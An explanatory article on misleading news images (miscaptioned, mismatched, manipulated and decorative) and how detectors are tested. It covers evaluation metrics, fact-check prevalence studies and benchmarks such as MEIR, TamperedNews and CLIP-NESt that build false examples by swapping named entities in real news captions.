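# Out-of-context and manipulated news images: how detection is tested and how benchmarks are built from real news

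## Kinds of misleading news image and the task set for detectors

An out-of-context image is a genuine photograph presented as showing something it does not. Such images make up a large part of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers deal with. Fact-checkers also deal with pictures edited or generated with software. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have written programs, usually called detectors, that judge whether a picture and its accompanying text together mislead. They test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of image-text pairs with known answers. Some benchmarks contain posts that really circulated. Others contain ordinary news photos and captions that researchers altered or reshuffled to produce many false examples with little effort.

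A typical real case is a photo of the grounds of the Glastonbury music festival in England covered in rubbish. It circulated with the claim that it showed the site in June 2022, after a speech on the environment by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, but the photo dates from 2015. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) uses it as its first example of image and text misleading together. The photo is unaltered, but the claim gives the wrong date and falsely links the rubbish to Thunberg's speech. Without the photo, the post would have had little force.

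### Captions, pairings, edits and decoration

The festival post is a miscaptioned image, a genuine photo with a caption that makes a false statement about it. For *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google, Duke University and three fact-checking organisations surveyed fact checks. They distinguish false claims about the date, the place, the identity of a person or object, and the circumstances, such as a celebration passed off as a riot. One of their examples is a picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore that was presented as the Tower One Hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. Often several details are wrong at once. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) describes a photo said to show the Indian Air Force flying 800 people out of Kabul in 2021. It came from a US Air Force evacuation in the Philippines in 2013.

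In a mismatched pair, by contrast, the text is true but belongs to another story. One such pair in *VERITE* starts from a photo of a railway that had collapsed into water, which people had passed off as damage from the Russia-Ukraine war in 2022. Papadopoulos and colleagues take the true account of the photo from the fact-checkers' article, use it as a caption, and search Google Images for a different photo that fits its keywords. The result is a true caption next to a genuine photo of another scene.

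*Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an X post reporting that Pakistan claimed to have shot down an Indian Rafale jet near Bahawalpur. The attached photo showed an Indian MiG-29 that had crashed in Rajasthan in September 2024. Pakistan may well have made the claim, in which case the text was accurate, but a reader would still have taken the photo for a picture of the Rafale.

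A manipulated image is a picture whose content somebody edited or generated. Tonglet and colleagues give the example of a photo that supposedly showed the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo supporting the Argentine team. Somebody had changed the picture on the television behind him, and in the original he was supporting Portugal. Other manipulated images are fully generated, such as the AI image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that went viral in March 2023.

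The remaining kind is a false claim with a merely decorative photo. In an example from *VERITE*, a post claiming that dead people turned up to vote carries a picture on the theme of voting. The picture is no evidence for the claim, which would be just as false without it. Papadopoulos and colleagues call such cases "asymmetric" because only one half of the pair is misleading. A manipulated image with a caption that only repeats what the picture appears to show is also asymmetric. They exclude both sorts from their benchmark because a program that looked at only the text or only the picture could catch them.

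The same image can count as a forgery in one dataset and as an out-of-context image in another. For example, an artist made a picture of a giant human skeleton for a digital art competition, and other people later shared it as an archaeological find. Tonglet and colleagues class the picture as fake. Under the rules of *AMMEBA*, an edited picture that began as open satire and later circulated without its satirical context counts mainly as a manipulation of context, because the deception began when somebody removed that context. *VERITE* similarly allows generated pictures if their makers did not intend to misinform.

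### Narrow and wide senses of "out-of-context"

Papers also differ in what they mean by "out-of-context", and this causes more confusion than the border cases do. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term only for pairs with a true caption, and put a photo with a false caption in a separate class, "miscaptioned". They separate the two because a miscaptioned pair has a falsehood introduced into its text, while in an out-of-context pair the falsehood arises only from putting a genuine photo with a true caption. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025), a collection of posts from X, applies the term when an authentic image comes from a different event than the one in the text, whether or not the text is true. It has another label for false text, and one post can carry both.

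In its widest usage, "out-of-context" covers any unaltered photo with a caption that misrepresents it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with readers in the United States, India and Singapore, uses the term this way. One item paired a photo of a 2020 parade in Ohio, at which Amish people supported President Trump, with the false caption that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024.

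Applying each scheme to the festival photo makes the differences plain.

| Work | Term | Scope of the term | The 2015 festival photo with the 2022 caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | out-of-context | true caption, photo from another context | outside the term; "miscaptioned" |
| Xiao and colleagues | image out-of-context | authentic photo from an event other than the one in the text | inside the term; false text is a further label |
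| Jaidka and colleagues | out-of-context | unaltered photo with a caption that misrepresents it | inside the term |
| Dufour and colleagues | context manipulation | any false assertion about what an image depicts, its origin or its nature | inside the term, under date |
| Borenstein and colleagues | mismatch | genuine image with the wrong person, time, place or event | inside the term, under time |

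The American fact-checking site Snopes rates some items "Miscaptioned". Papadopoulos and colleagues take this rating to imply a real link between the text and the picture, which a plain "false claim" need not have. They used the distinction to examine COSMOS, an earlier benchmark for out-of-context images whose false items come from Snopes. Of 200 pairs they drew at random, 52% were miscaptioned, 41% were false claims with a loosely associated picture, and 7% were false claims in which the caption merely reinforced a misleading picture. COSMOS was supposed to test detectors on genuine photos with a false account attached, but nearly half of the sample did not fit that description.

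### The task in formal terms

Despite the quarrel over names, most of this work shares one formal statement. An item is a pair $x = (I, C)$ of an image $I$ and a caption $C$ (or a longer text, in which case many authors write $T$). Each item has a label $y$, equal to 1 if the pair misinforms and 0 if it does not. Given $N$ labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, the aim is to find a function $f$ that maps a new pair to the right label:

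$$f(I, C) \rightarrow y, \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Authors vary the task statement to suit their data. Papadopoulos and colleagues use three labels instead of two: true, out-of-context in their narrow sense, and miscaptioned. Xiao and colleagues allow several images per post, $I = \{I_1, \dots, I_n\}$, and add to the input a set of evidence that the program retrieves from the web.

*VERITE* counts an image-caption pair as true only if the caption accurately describes the image's origin, content and context. Only the content is visible in the image, so two captions that describe the same content but give different origins or contexts can have opposite labels. For example, a truthful caption for the festival photo would agree with the false one on everything visible.

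A single binary label also doesn't show which part of a post is misleading. A program that outputs "misinformation" for the Rafale post gets the same score whether it detected that the aircraft type was wrong or only picked up on the breathless wording.

### Why a forgery detector cannot settle it

Forensic software detects forgeries by measuring the irregularities that editing and AI generation leave in an image's noise and compression. This is the right kind of tool for the Ronaldo photo, but the festival photo has no such traces. A correct report that the festival photo is authentic could even mislead a reader who took it as support for the caption. Dufour and colleagues write that context manipulations typically leave no forensic signal, because the image is often unmodified. They say that finding these manipulations means comparing different claims about the same image and working out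 which came earlier.

Detecting an edit does not prove that an image is misleading. People retouch photos for looks, and *AMMEBA* counts an edit as a manipulation only if it helps to create or support the false claim. Forensic tools also become less reliable as a picture is shared. Taking a screenshot may compress or resize it again, which weakens some forensic methods. Photographing a screen can remove the traces of editing entirely, because the new file is in every technical respect an original photo from a real camera.

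Human fact-checkers therefore look for evidence outside the picture. Tonglet and colleagues collected fact-checking articles from organisations in India, Kenya and South Sudan. Of these articles, 86% mention a reverse image search, in which a search engine finds pages that contain the same picture or a similar one. Under 2% mention working out the location from clues in the scene. The typical proof is an older copy of the photo with its original caption.

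Checking whether the picture shows what the text mentions is not a reliable substitute for outside evidence. News text is full of named entities, which are particular people, places, organisations or events mentioned by name (Papadopoulos and colleagues also count dates), and a photo seldom shows more than a few of them. The Amish parade photo cannot show a registration total or the state of Pennsylvania. True captions have the same gap. The one that dates the rubbish to Glastonbury in 2015 names a place and a year that nobody could read off the picture. An article that names a politician may be accurate even if its photo shows a parliament building, because the editor may just have needed an illustration. An entity missing from the photo is therefore weak evidence of falsehood, while a visible contradiction, such as the face of a different person, is much stronger.

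### Embeddings, cosine similarity and CLIP

To compare a photo with a sentence at all, a program needs to express both in the same form. It usually turns each into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the item in such a way that similar items get similar lists. One can think of the list as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

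$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one part that embeds images and another that embeds texts in the same space. OpenAI trained it on a very large number of online pictures and their accompanying text, so that a picture's embedding landed close to that of its own text and far from those of other texts. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings gives a rough score for how well a text fits a picture. To select evidence for each image, Tonglet and colleagues rank the web pages that a search returned by the similarity between the image's embedding and that of the page's text, and keep the top three.

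CLIP's score reflects how well a caption generally fits an image, not whether the caption is true. A caption about rubbish on a festival field fits the Glastonbury photo whether it dates the scene to 2015 or 2022, so CLIP would probably score the two versions nearly alike. Mismatched pairs give CLIP more evidence because the caption describes a different scene from the one in the photo, though a careful maker can choose a photo of a similar scene.

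### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector labels correctly. On a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false items, flipping a coin or labeling every item true gives an accuracy of about 50%.

Models with similar overall accuracy can make very different errors, so Xiao and colleagues also report accuracy separately for real and fake posts. In 2025 they tested two models, both since superseded, on 240 posts from X, half of them real and half fake, without supplying any evidence beyond the post. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 70.8% correctly and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 71.7%. But GPT-4o was right on 90.8% of the fake posts and only 50.8% of the real ones, while Gemini was right on 65% of the fake posts and 78.3% of the real ones. GPT-4o leaned towards "fake" and Gemini, less strongly, towards "real".

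Many detectors output a score and turn it into a label by comparing it with a threshold, so their accuracy depends on the threshold chosen. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this choice. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every true item ranks above every false one.

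Suppose that two true items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, where higher means more credible. There are four ways to pair a true item with a false one, and the true item scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. With the same ranking, accuracy is 50% at a threshold of 0.5 and 75% at a threshold of 0.3.

### How often fact-checkers meet each kind

The largest count is by Dufour and colleagues, whose 83 trained raters reviewed about 135,800 English-language fact checks from 166 websites between November 2021 and November 2023. Most of the fact checks were published since 2016. The raters assumed each fact check was correct and recorded what kind of media the false claim relied on. In recent years, about 80% of the claims relied on an image, video or audio clip. Images were the most common medium until 2022, when videos overtook them, and by the end of the study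 more than 60% of the claims with media involved video.

Among the images, context manipulations were the most common type as far back as the data allow a comparison. Images that only carried a false written claim came next, and images with altered or generated content came last. Dufour and colleagues point out that this order matches the effort involved, since a false caption requires no work on the image. They were surprised to find that in more than half of the context manipulations, the false account was written on the image itself. Such images spread easily because people can share them without retyping the claim. Most benchmarks therefore simplify what circulates by assuming that a photo comes with a separate caption.

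AI-generated images were a tiny share of altered images until early 2023. They then rose steeply, and by November they were nearly as common as either photos with edited text or other conventional edits. Altered images still did not outnumber images presented in a misleading context. Part of the increase reflects what fact-checkers chose to look at. Dufour and colleagues measured this by the average number of fact checks per image, which rose sharply for AI images around the time the fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket spread, and soon fell back to the level of conventional edits.

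Tonglet and colleagues find a flatter trend in their 1,676 images, which they took from fact-checking articles that the Wayback Machine, a web archive, saved between 2019 and 2023. Out-of-context images are the most common type throughout and peak in the summer of 2022, which coincides with the Kenyan general election and the end of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. The share of fake images stays low and stable, with no surge in 2023. The set is far smaller than *AMMEBA* and comes from only three organisations, Factly in India, PesaCheck in Kenya and 211Check in South Sudan. The language model GPT-4 assigned the types from the text of the articles. These limitations don't make the result wrong for East Africa and India, but neither this set nor *AMMEBA*, which is restricted to English, supports a claim about the whole world.

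Both datasets stop in 2023, and image generators have improved a great deal since then. The most direct recent statement comes from Jaidka and colleagues, who cite a yearly report by the image-verification site ImageWhisperer. They write that out-of-context media was the most common category of visual misinformation that 49 fact-checking organisations verified in 2026. They give no percentages. They also compare it with manipulated and AI-generated pictures separately, so those two categories together may well outnumber it.

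Borenstein and colleagues give a more detailed breakdown, based on 26,979 posts with images from X that users had corrected through the platform's Community Notes system. The posts date from January 2021 to January 2026 and are mostly in seven languages. The researchers merged earlier classifications into a scheme of 25 mechanisms under nine headings. "Mismatch" covers genuine photos presented with the wrong person, time, place or event. "Slanted" covers images that the post identifies correctly but interprets misleadingly, for example by exaggeration. One post announced that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was banned on all Apple and Google devices, above a screenshot of a report that the app was blocked in Italy and some other countries. Other headings include decorative images, fake images, manipulated images and false claims written out in the image.

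Slanted images were the most common, with over 7,000 posts, followed by decorative images and then mismatches. Wholly fake images were about as frequent as edited ones. Mismatches were strongly over-represented in posts about armed conflict, which fits the habit of reusing old war footage. A vision-language model (one that processes pictures and text together) assigned the labels, and the authors judged 79.3% of them correct in a sample they checked by hand. Two authors had independently labelled 100 posts and agreed on the main mechanism about 65% of the time. The ranking of the main categories is probably sound, but small differences between them mean little.

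Borenstein and colleagues then used the same model and scheme to classify 3,629 items from *AMMEBA*, and mismatch was the most common category. Part of the difference comes from sampling, because they included only items in which the image played an active part, which excludes most decorative pictures. This does not explain why slanted images are no longer the most common. The likelier reason is that professional fact-checkers and volunteers on X choose different things to correct. An investigator can establish and publish the correct date of a misdated photo, whereas an exaggerated reading of a real photo is open to dispute.

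### What the counts cannot show

This selection affects every figure above. Dufour and colleagues say they cannot assume that fact-checked claims have the same mix as all false claims, though they regard fact checks as a reasonable sample. There is reason to suspect particular biases. Nearly every fact check in their data that mentions a reverse image search reports a successful one, which they attribute to investigators leaving failed searches out of the article. If some investigations also end because no original photo is found, published fact checks will over-represent pictures whose originals can be found. Deletion adds another bias, because platforms remove false posts and the links in old fact checks go dead. Dufour and colleagues expect the more harmful posts to disappear sooner.

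The share of images that are AI-generated is especially uncertain. Raters for *AMMEBA* recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact check described it that way, so some images with the hallmarks of generation were not recorded as such. Identifying AI content has not become easier as generators have improved. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) studied 112 articles from January 2025 to March 2026 in which the British charity Full Fact had raised the possibility of AI in a video, image, audio clip or text. Of these, 33 were unequivocal that AI had been used, and another 13 called it "almost certain" or something close to that. The other 66 used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood of AI. The number of AI cases in the collection is therefore 33, 46 or as many as 112, depending on how much certainty is required.

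Counting items does not measure their influence either. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 claims had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, often because the topic was trivial or too few people believed them. *AMMEBA* does not measure how much more persuasive one type of image is than another.

The largest gap is the lack of data on what fraction of ordinary posts with photos is false. Fact-checkers examine suspicious posts, and Community Notes attach to disputed ones, so neither source shows this fraction, and a detector's usefulness depends on it. With the accuracies that Xiao and colleagues measured, GPT-4o would flag about 91% of false posts and 49% of true ones. If one post in twenty were false, a figure chosen for illustration, only about one flag in eleven would be right.

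## Building a benchmark by replacing names in real articles

Entity replacement is one way to turn genuine news into false examples. A program replaces a named entity in a true text with another of the same type, such as one city with another, and leaves the photo unchanged. The original text counts as pristine and the altered one as falsified, so nobody has to judge each item. How hard the altered text is to detect, and whether it is actually false, depends mostly on how the program picks the new name.

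### MEIR and its reference set

In *Deep Multimodal Image-Repurposing Detection*, Sabir, AbdAlmageed and colleagues (2018) introduced MEIR (Multimodal Entity Image Repurposing), a dataset that keeps each photo's caption and changes only names in it. They found an earlier dataset, MAIM, too easy because it gave each photo a random caption from another photo. They observed that real hoaxes tend to change one detail and leave the rest plausible. For example, a photo of the Ku Klux Klan circulated as a picture of the 1924 Democratic National Convention, and a photo of a protest in Chile circulated as one from North Dakota.

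The data came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Each item, called a package, consists of a photo, the user's description, and the place where the user took the photo, as GPS coordinates and place names. Sabir and colleagues first grouped related packages. Two packages could be related only if they were within about 1.3 km of each other and their photos and texts were similar enough by cosine similarity. The researchers set the threshold after judging 200 pairs by hand.

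A name-finding program then marked the people, organisations and locations in the captions, and the researchers swapped names of the same type between packages from unrelated groups. They replaced every mention of that type so that no clues remained. If a caption's location changed from London to Paris, its coordinates and any mention of England had to change too. Of the 57,940 packages in the test and training material, 28,976 have an altered name, which is a location in 14,397, a person in 7,337 and an organisation in 7,242.

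About half of each group went unaltered into a separate reference set of 82,156 packages. A detector is supposed to search this set for an unaltered package related to the one it is checking and compare the two. One altered caption reads "Ex Convento at Dorena Bridge completed in 1555". Dorena Bridge is in Oregon, but the reference set contains a similar photo whose caption places the building at Cuilapan de Guerrero in Mexico.

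Someone checking a news photo can't count on finding a related package. A photo of this morning's flood may have none yet, and any that exists won't already be in a clean collection with the suspect item. Even within MEIR, the search worked less well on altered items, because false names and coordinates also mislead it. Using photo, text and coordinates together, Sabir and colleagues ranked a related package first for 93.6% of the unaltered items but only 66.1% of the altered ones.

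Müller-Budack, Theiner and colleagues (2020), in *Multimodal Analytics for Real-world News using Measures of Cross-modal Entity Consistency*, add that such reference sets are hard to collect automatically and cover only the people and places that happen to be in them. They also found MEIR's captions too short and too private to stand in for news. In one example, a caption about a going-away party, the person moves out of Las Vegas in one version and out of Putney in the other, and no public source could settle which is right. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, also decline to assume a perfect reference set. *MEG* (2020) presents a detector, tested on MEIR, that still depends on a reference set, and lists searching the web instead as future work.

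### TamperedNews: finding and linking the names

Müller-Budack and colleagues wanted test data for a system that collects its own comparison photos from the web, so they needed articles about people and places whose photos can be found there. They started from BreakingNews, a corpus of about 100,000 English-language articles from 2014 on subjects from sport to health care. The text and photo were still available for 72,561 of these articles, which became TamperedNews.

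The program has to identify the people an article names before it can replace them. Müller-Budack and colleagues tried several tools and chose to combine two. The tool spaCy marks words that look like names, and Wikifier proposes a Wikipedia entry for each name. Their combined output links the names to Wikidata, a public database that gives every entity an identifier and a list of facts, such as a person's citizenship or a city's coordinates.

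Their later paper, *Multimodal news analytics using measures of cross-modal entity and context consistency* (2021), describes the steps in detail. For each name, the program takes Wikifier's candidate with the highest PageRank, a score of how well connected an entry is, and drops it if the score is below 0.0001. If Wikifier has no suggestion, the program searches Wikidata directly. It then takes the type of name from Wikidata, not from spaCy. A person must be listed there as human, a location must have coordinates, and an event must be on a list from EventKG, a database of events. The program drops a first name on its own if it matches no entry. Streets and buildings count as locations, just as countries do, because they have coordinates. Unlike MEIR, the method has no category for organisations.

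Accurate linking matters as much for the replacements as for the originals, because the program reads gender, citizenship, class and position from the linked entry. "Hanover" may mean the German city or one in the United States, and "Tesla" the carmaker or the inventor. If the program links a story about the German Hanover to the American one, it will look for nearby replacements in the United States without reporting an error. The first release had a fault that affected about 5% of the linked entities, which Müller-Budack and colleagues corrected in the 2021 version.

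They also removed rare names, keeping only people and places that occur in at least ten articles and events that occur in at least three. In the corrected version, this leaves 4,772 people, 3,464 places and 875 events. About 33,700 articles name at least one of the people, about 66,500 one of the places and about 15,500 one of the events. Articles that name any people name four on average. The cut-offs discard most irrelevant entities, as intended, but they also limit the benchmark to well-known names, so it doesn't cover false claims about someone like a village mayor.

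### The replacement rules

For every article, Müller-Budack and colleagues made several altered sets of names, each by a different rule. The simplest rule swaps a name for a random one of the same type. Three stricter rules for people require the new person to have the same gender, the same country of citizenship, or both.

A new place must share at least one Wikidata class with the old one, such as "city" or "country", and lie 25 to 200 km, 200 to 750 km or 750 to 2,500 km away from it. The 2021 paper describes these distance bands as region, country and continent level. Events have a stricter rule, under which the new event must belong to the same parent class as the old one, such as sports competitions or natural disasters.

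To test whether a photo's general scene suits the article as a whole, the researchers use all the nouns in the text, about 121 per article. There is no single name to replace, so they replace the photo instead. One set uses a random photo from another article, and three more draw at random from the 25%, 10% or 5% of photos that look most like the original. Even the 5% group contains more than 3,600 of the 72,561 photos, so some replacements may not look much like the original.

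Each restriction removes an easy way to spot the swap. If a woman's name replaces David Cameron's, a program can detect the change by telling men from women in the photo, without recognising Cameron. If Tokyo replaces Brussels, the street signs and building styles may be enough, but a town in the next province has similar streets. Photos of two football tournaments look more alike than photos of a tournament and an earthquake. The citizenship rule probably matters more for the text than for the picture, because it keeps a story about British politics among British people. The stricter rules for places and events lowered the scores of the researchers' own system, while the stricter rules for people hardly changed them.

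### One article under every rule

Müller-Budack and colleagues reproduce part of an article that illustrates the rules. Its writer is appalled by Barack Obama's behaviour at a news conference in Brussels with David Cameron, then the British prime minister, where Obama was asked whether Scotland should stay in the UK. The linked names in the passage are Obama, Cameron, Brussels, Scotland and the UK.

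Checking the place rule requires a distance. The great-circle distance is the shortest path between two points over the surface of the earth. For latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$, longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$ and an earth radius $R$ of 6,371 km it is

$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}.$$

Brussels lies at 50.85° north and 4.35° east, and Paris at 48.86° north and 2.35° east. The two terms under the root are 0.000302 and 0.000127, so the distance is about 264 km, which puts Paris in the middle band. Antwerp, at 41 km, is in the nearest band, and Rome, at about 1,170 km, is in the farthest.

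The replacements in the table illustrate what each rule allows and are not entries from the released data. The event rows assume that the article also names the 2014 Scottish independence referendum.

| Rule | Original | Possible replacement | Why it qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, random | David Cameron | Serena Williams | any person will do |
| Person, same gender | David Cameron | François Hollande | a man |
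| Person, same citizenship | David Cameron | J. K. Rowling | British |
| Person, both | David Cameron | Andy Murray | a British man |
| Place, random | Brussels | Lake Victoria | any location will do |
| Place, 750–2,500 km | Brussels | Rome | a city about 1,170 km away |
| Place, 200–750 km | Brussels | Paris | a city 264 km away |
| Place, 25–200 km | Brussels | Antwerp | a city 41 km away |
| Event, random | Scottish referendum, 2014 | Wimbledon | any event will do |
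| Event, same parent class | Scottish referendum, 2014 | Quebec referendum, 1995 | also a referendum |
| Scene, random | photo of the news conference | photo of a football match | from another article |
| Scene, most similar 5% | photo of the news conference | photo of another news conference | looks much the same |

No rule mentions occupation, so Andy Murray can replace Cameron under the strictest rule for people just as well as Cameron's rival Ed Miliband can. Murray is a good substitute for testing whether a program recognises Cameron's face, but a reader might suspect the swap from the text alone, because a tennis player would be out of place at a news conference with the American president. This is one plausible reason why Luo and colleagues' model, which saw only the names, nearly matched the original system and beat it when places were replaced with nearby ones.

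Each altered set changes only one type of name. The sets that change people keep Brussels, and the sets that change places keep Cameron. Müller-Budack and colleagues justify this by saying that makers of fake news commonly alter only one type to stay credible. But the program replaces every name of that type, so the sets that change people replace Obama as well as Cameron. These sets therefore test a photo against entirely different people, which is easier than finding one false name among several true ones.

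### When no candidate fits

When a name has no valid replacement, Müller-Budack and colleagues use a random candidate that meets most of the other criteria. This is likely to happen to the UK in the Brussels article. Wikidata gives each country's position as a single point, and by that measure the nearest other sovereign state is Ireland, some 300 to 450 km away depending on the points used. That is beyond the 200 km limit, so unless a nearer place shares another class with the UK, the program has to use a candidate that breaks the distance rule.

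The researchers report results for articles about continents in all three distance bands, including 25 to 200 km. But the midpoints of the seven continents in the data are all much more than 200 km apart, so the replacements in that band must be fallbacks or places that share some vaguer class with a continent. The set labeled "25 to 200 km" therefore fits its label closely for towns and cities but much more loosely for large places.

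### News400

To try the method in another language and period, Müller-Budack and colleagues collected 400 articles from the websites of three German newspapers, *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, *Hannoversche Allgemeine* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The articles date from August 2018 to January 2019 and cover politics, economics, sport and travel. The replacement rules are the same as in TamperedNews, except that names are included no matter how rarely they occur. The corrected version has 397 articles, which name 413 different people, 434 places and 39 events. With only 39 events to choose from, there will often be no replacement in the same parent class, so the fallback is probably used more often than in the English data.

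The small size allowed a manual check that was not feasible for 72,561 articles. Three annotators looked at each article and recorded whether the photo showed at least one of the people, places or events named in the text, and whether the general scene matched the text. The researchers ran their tests only on articles that passed. The photo showed a named person in 116 of the 320 articles that name people, a named place in 69 of 389, and a named event in 31 of 166. The general scene matched the text in 91 of the 397 articles.

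These numbers come from ordinary reporting in established newspapers. In nearly two thirds of the articles that name people, the photo shows none of them. In more than four fifths of the articles that name places, the annotators could not confirm that the photo shows any of those places.

### Random and CLIP-guided swapping

Later researchers applied entity replacement to photo captions, mainly to produce training data in bulk. *Synthetic Misinformers* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) compares several procedures on VisualNews. This collection contains about 1.26 million captioned photos from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, sorted into 159 topics.

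Their simpler procedure, R-NESt, finds all the entities in a caption and replaces each with a random one of the same type. It works like the random rule of TamperedNews, except that each replacement must come from the same topic, such as elections or the environment. It produced 924,586 false pairs from about 1,008,000 true training pairs.

For each captioned photo, CLIP-NESt finds the closest photo-caption pair on the same topic in CLIP's embedding space and swaps entities of the same type between the two captions. Its three versions search by similar photo, by similar caption, or by the two in alternation. If the closest pair has no entity of a matching type with a different name, the program moves on to the next closest, to avoid replacing a name with itself. Each version yields between 835,537 and 859,618 false pairs.

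A caption that Luo and colleagues print from the same collection shows the difference: "David Cameron and entourage have returned to the European Council headquarters." R-NESt might change this to say that Kofi Annan has returned to the headquarters of Greenpeace. If the closest caption were about Angela Merkel at a Nato summit, CLIP-NESt would have Merkel and her entourage returning to the headquarters of Nato, which sounds like news. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected swaps between similar captions to give more believable misinformation, because such captions tend to contain related names.

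Both procedures also replace dates, which TamperedNews and MEIR leave unchanged, even though MEIR's packages include the date and time of the photo. Old photos with new dates are among the most common real cases. *COVE* (2025), a paper on recovering the true context of a photo, cites a 2024 count in which false captions most often altered the date or the event (around 25% each), followed by the location (around 18%). A detector could score perfectly on TamperedNews without comparing dates with photos, and it would miss a case like the rubbish at Glastonbury in 2015.

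### Swaps that break the sentence

A type label does not capture everything about how a name fits into a sentence, so some replacements read oddly. Sabir and colleagues wrote that a human is unlikely to see through the alterations in MEIR, and some of their printed examples are convincing, such as "Space pod modelled in Lego by Neil Gaiman", where the original builder was called Dilip. Others are easier to spot, such as a car enthusiasts' meeting that became the "28th Environment Agency Convention" and a Queensland rally that became "The Numismatic Guaranty Corporation Sunday competition". In another example, the credit for the photographer Sean McGrath became "Blotts Photography". The program had taken "Blotts" from a caption about the Harry Potter films, where it is half the name of a shop, and labelled it a person.

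Longer articles contain more details that can contradict the replaced names. *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models* (Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group in Hannover, illustrates the method with a story about Ed Sheeran. His album X had displaced Lana Del Rey's at the top of the charts shortly before he performed on the Pyramid stage at Glastonbury. The paper replaces Sheeran with Harry Styles, Del Rey with Selena Gomez, and Glastonbury with the Isle of Wight. These names are well chosen because Styles is also a British man, Gomez is also an American woman, and the Isle of Wight also has a music festival, about 115 km from Glastonbury. But the printed text would still mention the album X and the Pyramid stage, which anybody who follows pop music would connect with Sheeran and Glastonbury.

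The program also replaces each name separately, even though names in the same sentence depend on each other. In the Brussels article, Wales can replace Scotland in the 200 to 750 km band because their centers are about 500 km apart, and Ireland can replace the UK. If the program makes both replacements, the text describes a news conference with a question about whether Wales should remain in Ireland.

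The public release of TamperedNews, *TamperedNews & News400 (IJMIR'21 Update)* (2022), supplies links to the original articles and photos and lists of the true and false names, but no rewritten articles. The lists are enough for a system that checks each name against the photo. Anyone who wants a false text for a reader or a language model has to insert the names and then deal with the mismatches, such as "she" in an article that now concerns a man or "the prime minister" before a tennis player's name.

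*NewsCaption* (2024) has a model write a whole new caption around names chosen in advance, which avoids the awkward joins left by replacing names in an existing caption. It also aims to avoid searching a large collection for a suitable match, as swapping and matching methods must, with no guarantee that one exists. However, because only the false captions are written by a model and the true ones come from journalists, the writing style may give away the label.

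### Swaps that leave the text true

A replacement name can also leave the sentence true, but the benchmark still counts it as falsified. For example, if an article reports that David Cameron attended a European summit in Brussels, replacing his name with Angela Merkel's gives another true sentence, because she attended the same summits. The photo may even show both leaders, in which case the altered sentence matches the image too.

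The makers took some precautions against swaps that leave a statement true. Sabir and colleagues exchanged names only between unrelated groups of packages. TamperedNews links names to Wikidata, so "Britain" and "the UK" lead to the same entry and cannot replace each other by accident. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare names as written in the caption and describe no linking step, so replacing one of those names with the other would presumably count as a change. None of these precautions involves checking the finished statement against the facts, so it is unknown how often a swap produces a true one.

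Stricter rules for choosing a replacement make a swap harder to detect, but they also make it more likely that the altered item is still true. A random replacement for Brussels will almost certainly be false. Antwerp is close enough to share its weather, strikes and government, so a story about a storm in Brussels may also be true of Antwerp. CLIP-NESt picks the most similar captioned photo in the same topic, which may well come from the same event. These errors limit the accuracy a detector can achieve on the benchmark. If one falsified item in twenty were in fact true, a flawless detector would score 97.5% on a balanced test.

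Replacing a name can also produce a caption that misdescribes the photo but is true of another event. For example, the edited caption under a photo of Cameron says that Merkel returned to a headquarters in Brussels with an entourage, which she must have done at some time. The item is therefore closer to a mismatched pair than to a miscaptioned image, although it was made by editing the text.

### Names the photo never showed

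The most common difficulty, reflected in the News400 count, is that a photo may not show the person whose name is replaced. If a photo of a parliament building illustrates a story about a politician, replacing the politician's name doesn't create a contradiction with the photo. Luo and colleagues make the same point about captions, using the example of one that mentions Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally when the photo shows only Romney.

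Checking every TamperedNews article by hand was not feasible, so Müller-Budack and colleagues report scores on the quarter or half of the articles whose true names best match the photo according to their own system. This removes many unsolvable articles, but it also favors those on which their system already works well. In 2021, they acknowledged that a different system would select different articles.

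Tahmasebi and colleagues replaced this shortcut with human judgement on a sample. An annotator, who could use the web, marked which names the photo depicts. In the English sample, 293 of 5,860 names (5%) were marked as depicted, and in the German one 1,705 of 7,263. The English share is probably too low for published articles, because the sample may include false names from the altered sets. It contains 2,940 people in 104 articles, or 28 per article, while TamperedNews articles that name people average four. Each name has its own label, so a test can check whether a particular person is in the photo without assuming that all the original names are depicted.

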